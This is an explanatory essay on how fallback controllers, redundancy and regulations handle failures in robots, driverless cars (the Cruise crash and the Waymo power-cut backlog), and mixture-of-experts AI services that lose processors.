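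d = v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. So the simple controller has to take over at the first check when the wall is less than 27 metres away, or slightly earlier if the complex controller might be accelerating.

For a machine with many changing quantities, engineers look for a region of states around the target with a similar guarantee. They write the state as a list of numbers x, such as position errors and speeds, and look for a matrix P and a limit c such that, whenever

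xᵀPx ≤ c

the simple controller makes the left side shrink. A machine that starts inside this region then stays there and settles at its target. The region must also lie entirely within the machine's safety limits, and its edge is the switching point.

If engineers overestimate this region, the switch can come too late, and if they underestimate it, the simple controller keeps taking over unnecessarily and the system loses the performance that justified the complex one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce this loss by using several backup controllers and working out in advance which situations each can handle. In tests on a wheeled robot whose complex controller had learned to follow a path by imitation, the backups kept the robot safe, and each decision took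 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

Switching back too soon can also make the system unstable, because rapid alternation between two controllers may do so even if each is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore has the system stay under the simple controller for a minimum time before switching back.

Sha argued that the backup should be simple because development effort is limited. In his model, a program becomes less reliable as its complexity rises and more reliable as more effort is spent on it. If one complex program works 90% of the time when it gets all the development effort, three versions that each get a third of that effort would each work only 73% of the time. A majority vote among them would work 82% of the time, even if they failed independently. By this model, it's better to build one complex program and add a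 backup that is simple enough to get right with little effort. The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its second controller uses control laws from the older 747. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the range that the second controller can handle.

Simplex suits robots and aircraft much better than language models. Engineers can measure a robot's position and predict how it will move, but nobody has a formula for telling which half-written answers can still be corrected. Nor does anyone have a small verified program that can answer medical questions in a language model's place, so a chatbot's simple fallback is usually to give no answer. Even for a robot, the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor has accurate information about the robot's state.

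### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise's 2024 filing includes an analysis it commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published timelines. The times below are in seconds after the car hit the pedestrian.

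| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian, who is crossing against the signal |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands because it detects something in its way |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
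| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car would make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious collision, but move to the outermost lane after a milder one. To choose between these responses, the software used the object's position just before contact to work out where the impact had occurred. The car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the response for a milder collision.

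A second error made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have left it where it was. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, which caused the software to pull the car over anyway.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The cameras and lasers were working, and a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The car wasn't damaged in the ordinary sense, but its internal picture of the world was wrong. The manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk relied on that picture, whereas engineers who design a fallback often assume it won't depend on whatever has failed in the main system.

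A much cruder check finally stopped the car. The trapped pedestrian was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and did not detect that anybody was under the car. Without this check, the car could have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it used the wheels rather than the cameras, lasers or map.

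Software in 950 vehicles was recalled because it could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2023).

Exponent concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid the first impact and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. Koopman objects that the car could have stopped in time. Both rely on the same calculation, in which the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The pedestrian landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited until then would have had to react instantly. Koopman's stronger point is that the car kept accelerating even though it had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its own predictions were consistent with a collision between them.

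Exponent and Koopman agree that the car moved again too soon. Exponent says that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman recommends a short wait for human help after any collision, even if the car blocks the road. He also criticizes the industry's term for the result of such a manoeuvre, "minimal risk condition", because it is defined only as a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, and other actions may carry less risk.

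### When a whole fleet waits for help

When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars were waiting for human help at once that they blocked streets. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

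Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute from Waymo's cars, or 40 in total. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to ask. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to say how many remote workers it has per car. But the example shows how a precaution that works well for one car can fail when one cause makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time, just as a common-cause failure defeats a majority vote.

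Waymo did not say in its first account how many cars had stopped. In January, answering questions from the state regulator, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests began to run well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

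The city's records describe more serious effects. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation where the power cut began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., when the service had stopped taking passengers but its cars were still on the streets.

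The accounts differ on some of the numbers. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city's count is probably too low, since its staff were busy with the emergency and left many incidents unrecorded. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. But it also says that over 1,500 cars stalled, apparently counting stops as cars. The count of stops isn't an exact measure of the harm, because Waymo says it includes waits in ordinary traffic.

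Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having no power so that cars there need to make fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may not help with other events that affect many cars at once, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure, which could also cut the cars off from the people who answer their requests. SFMTA points out that the risk grows with the size of the fleet.

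The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while many Waymo cars waited when they could safely have moved. Koopman suggests the two problems may be connected, because public anger at driverless cars blocking streets could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

### Machines that adapt to damage

Some robots can learn to work around damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that usually learned to walk again in under two minutes after losing a leg or suffering other damage.

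Before the robot was damaged, a computer simulated it and built a map of about 13,000 different ways of walking, with a predicted speed for each. The gaits differed in how much each leg touched the ground. After the damage, the robot went through the following steps:

1. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed for a few seconds and measured how fast it moved.
2. If the gait was slower than predicted, it lowered the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. A gait that relied heavily on a missing leg would therefore also count against others that relied on the same leg.
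3. It tried the gait that now looked best.
4. It stopped searching when a gait it had tried was at least 90% as fast as the best prediction for any other.

The robot needed an accurate measurement of its own speed, but it didn't need to find out what was broken. It also had to survive its failed attempts. A walking robot can survive a few stumbles, but a car carrying passengers can't safely experiment with its steering in traffic.

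In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues trained a robot's model of its own movement to adjust quickly to recent experience. Their small legged robot could then adapt to a missing leg while moving, without a separate period of trial and error.

NASA's flight tests of adaptation had more mixed results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report on flights of the NF-15B, a modified fighter aircraft with a neural network that adjusted its controls. The software simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, the up-and-down movement of its nose. But the aircraft also became prone to rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reactions reinforced each other. Adaptation can therefore restore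 some performance and still make a vehicle harder to control, because the pilot has to learn how the damaged aircraft behaves while its controls are changing.

### AI services that lose some of their machines

If a mixture-of-experts model's experts are spread across several processors and one processor fails, the operator can stop and restart the service, or continue without the experts on that processor. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) rejects both options, because restarting makes the service unavailable and continuing may leave the model incomplete.

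*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Huawei uses to recover from such failures. If another processor holds copies of the missing experts, the system sends their work there. If not, it can give the failed processor's job to another processor and load the missing weights from disk. It can also block the router from choosing the missing experts, so each token goes to the next-best ones. Requests in progress continue from the text already written, although the system has to redo some of the computation.

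In a test with the model DeepSeek V3 on 80 processors, a full restart took 83.1 seconds. The quickest recovery took 10.2 seconds, and one that had to load weights from disk took about 53 seconds.

To find out what continuing without experts costs, Li's group disabled a growing share of them and ran ten standard tests. They disabled either evenly spaced experts or, as a harsher case, the ones the model used most for each test:

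| Experts lost | Average score, evenly spaced | Average score, most used | School maths, evenly spaced | School maths, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1 in 32 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| 1 in 8 | 66.8% | 66.3% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| 1 in 4 | 64.1% | 62.5% | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 63.1% | 54.2% | 52.3% | 11.1% |

Losing one expert in 32 barely changed the model's scores, so a service spread over at least 32 processors could apparently keep running after losing one. With larger losses, the average score is misleading. When the model lost the most-used eighth of its experts, its average score fell by two points but its maths score fell by ten.

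These results seem to conflict with the finding that losing ten particular experts ruined DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3, most likely because the two experiments tested different things. None of Li's ten tests requires long reasoning, where the loss of critical experts did the most damage. The experts that Li's group disabled may also not have included the critical ones, and the next-best experts took over their work, whereas the earlier experiment skipped the missing experts. An operator who wants to rely on the one-in-32 figure should therefore test long answers too, and keep a spare copy of every critical expert. Operators usually copy the busiest experts, which may leave out a critical expert that is seldom used.

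Services that combine several complete models may be less exposed to this problem. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025) describes a system that sends each question to a few of seven language models and lets them exchange information. Removing one of the seven without retraining lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.57 points.

ReviveMoE responds only to obvious failures. A processor that is still running but computing wrongly wouldn't trigger it, so the service would keep using that processor. Deciding whether to stop or continue is possible only after something has detected the fault.

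### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. It requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers can achieve partly through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't specify how much of that accuracy must remain after a fault, or how long a system may run in a degraded state.

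The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses it lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in 2024. It describes how manufacturers can derive safety requirements for an AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle and collect evidence that the component meets them. It sets no general limit on how much worse a damaged component may perform, so each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own.

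Aviation has the clearest numerical target. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than about one in a billion flight hours. But this target applies to the aircraft's systems, and there is no accepted way to convert it into a score for a neural network. Testing alone can't confirm such a low rate, as Butler and Finelli argued for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for learned components, and in November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed guidance on trustworthy AI.

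California's regulator has at least defined a measure of degraded service for driverless taxis, which is the number of stops lasting two minutes or more. Waymo has reported these stops, but the count doesn't show whether a car was blocking an ambulance or waiting in a side street, and the company has claimed confidentiality for the detailed records. SFMTA has asked the state to release the location and duration of each stop, and to require companies to have emergency plans and update them as their fleets grow.
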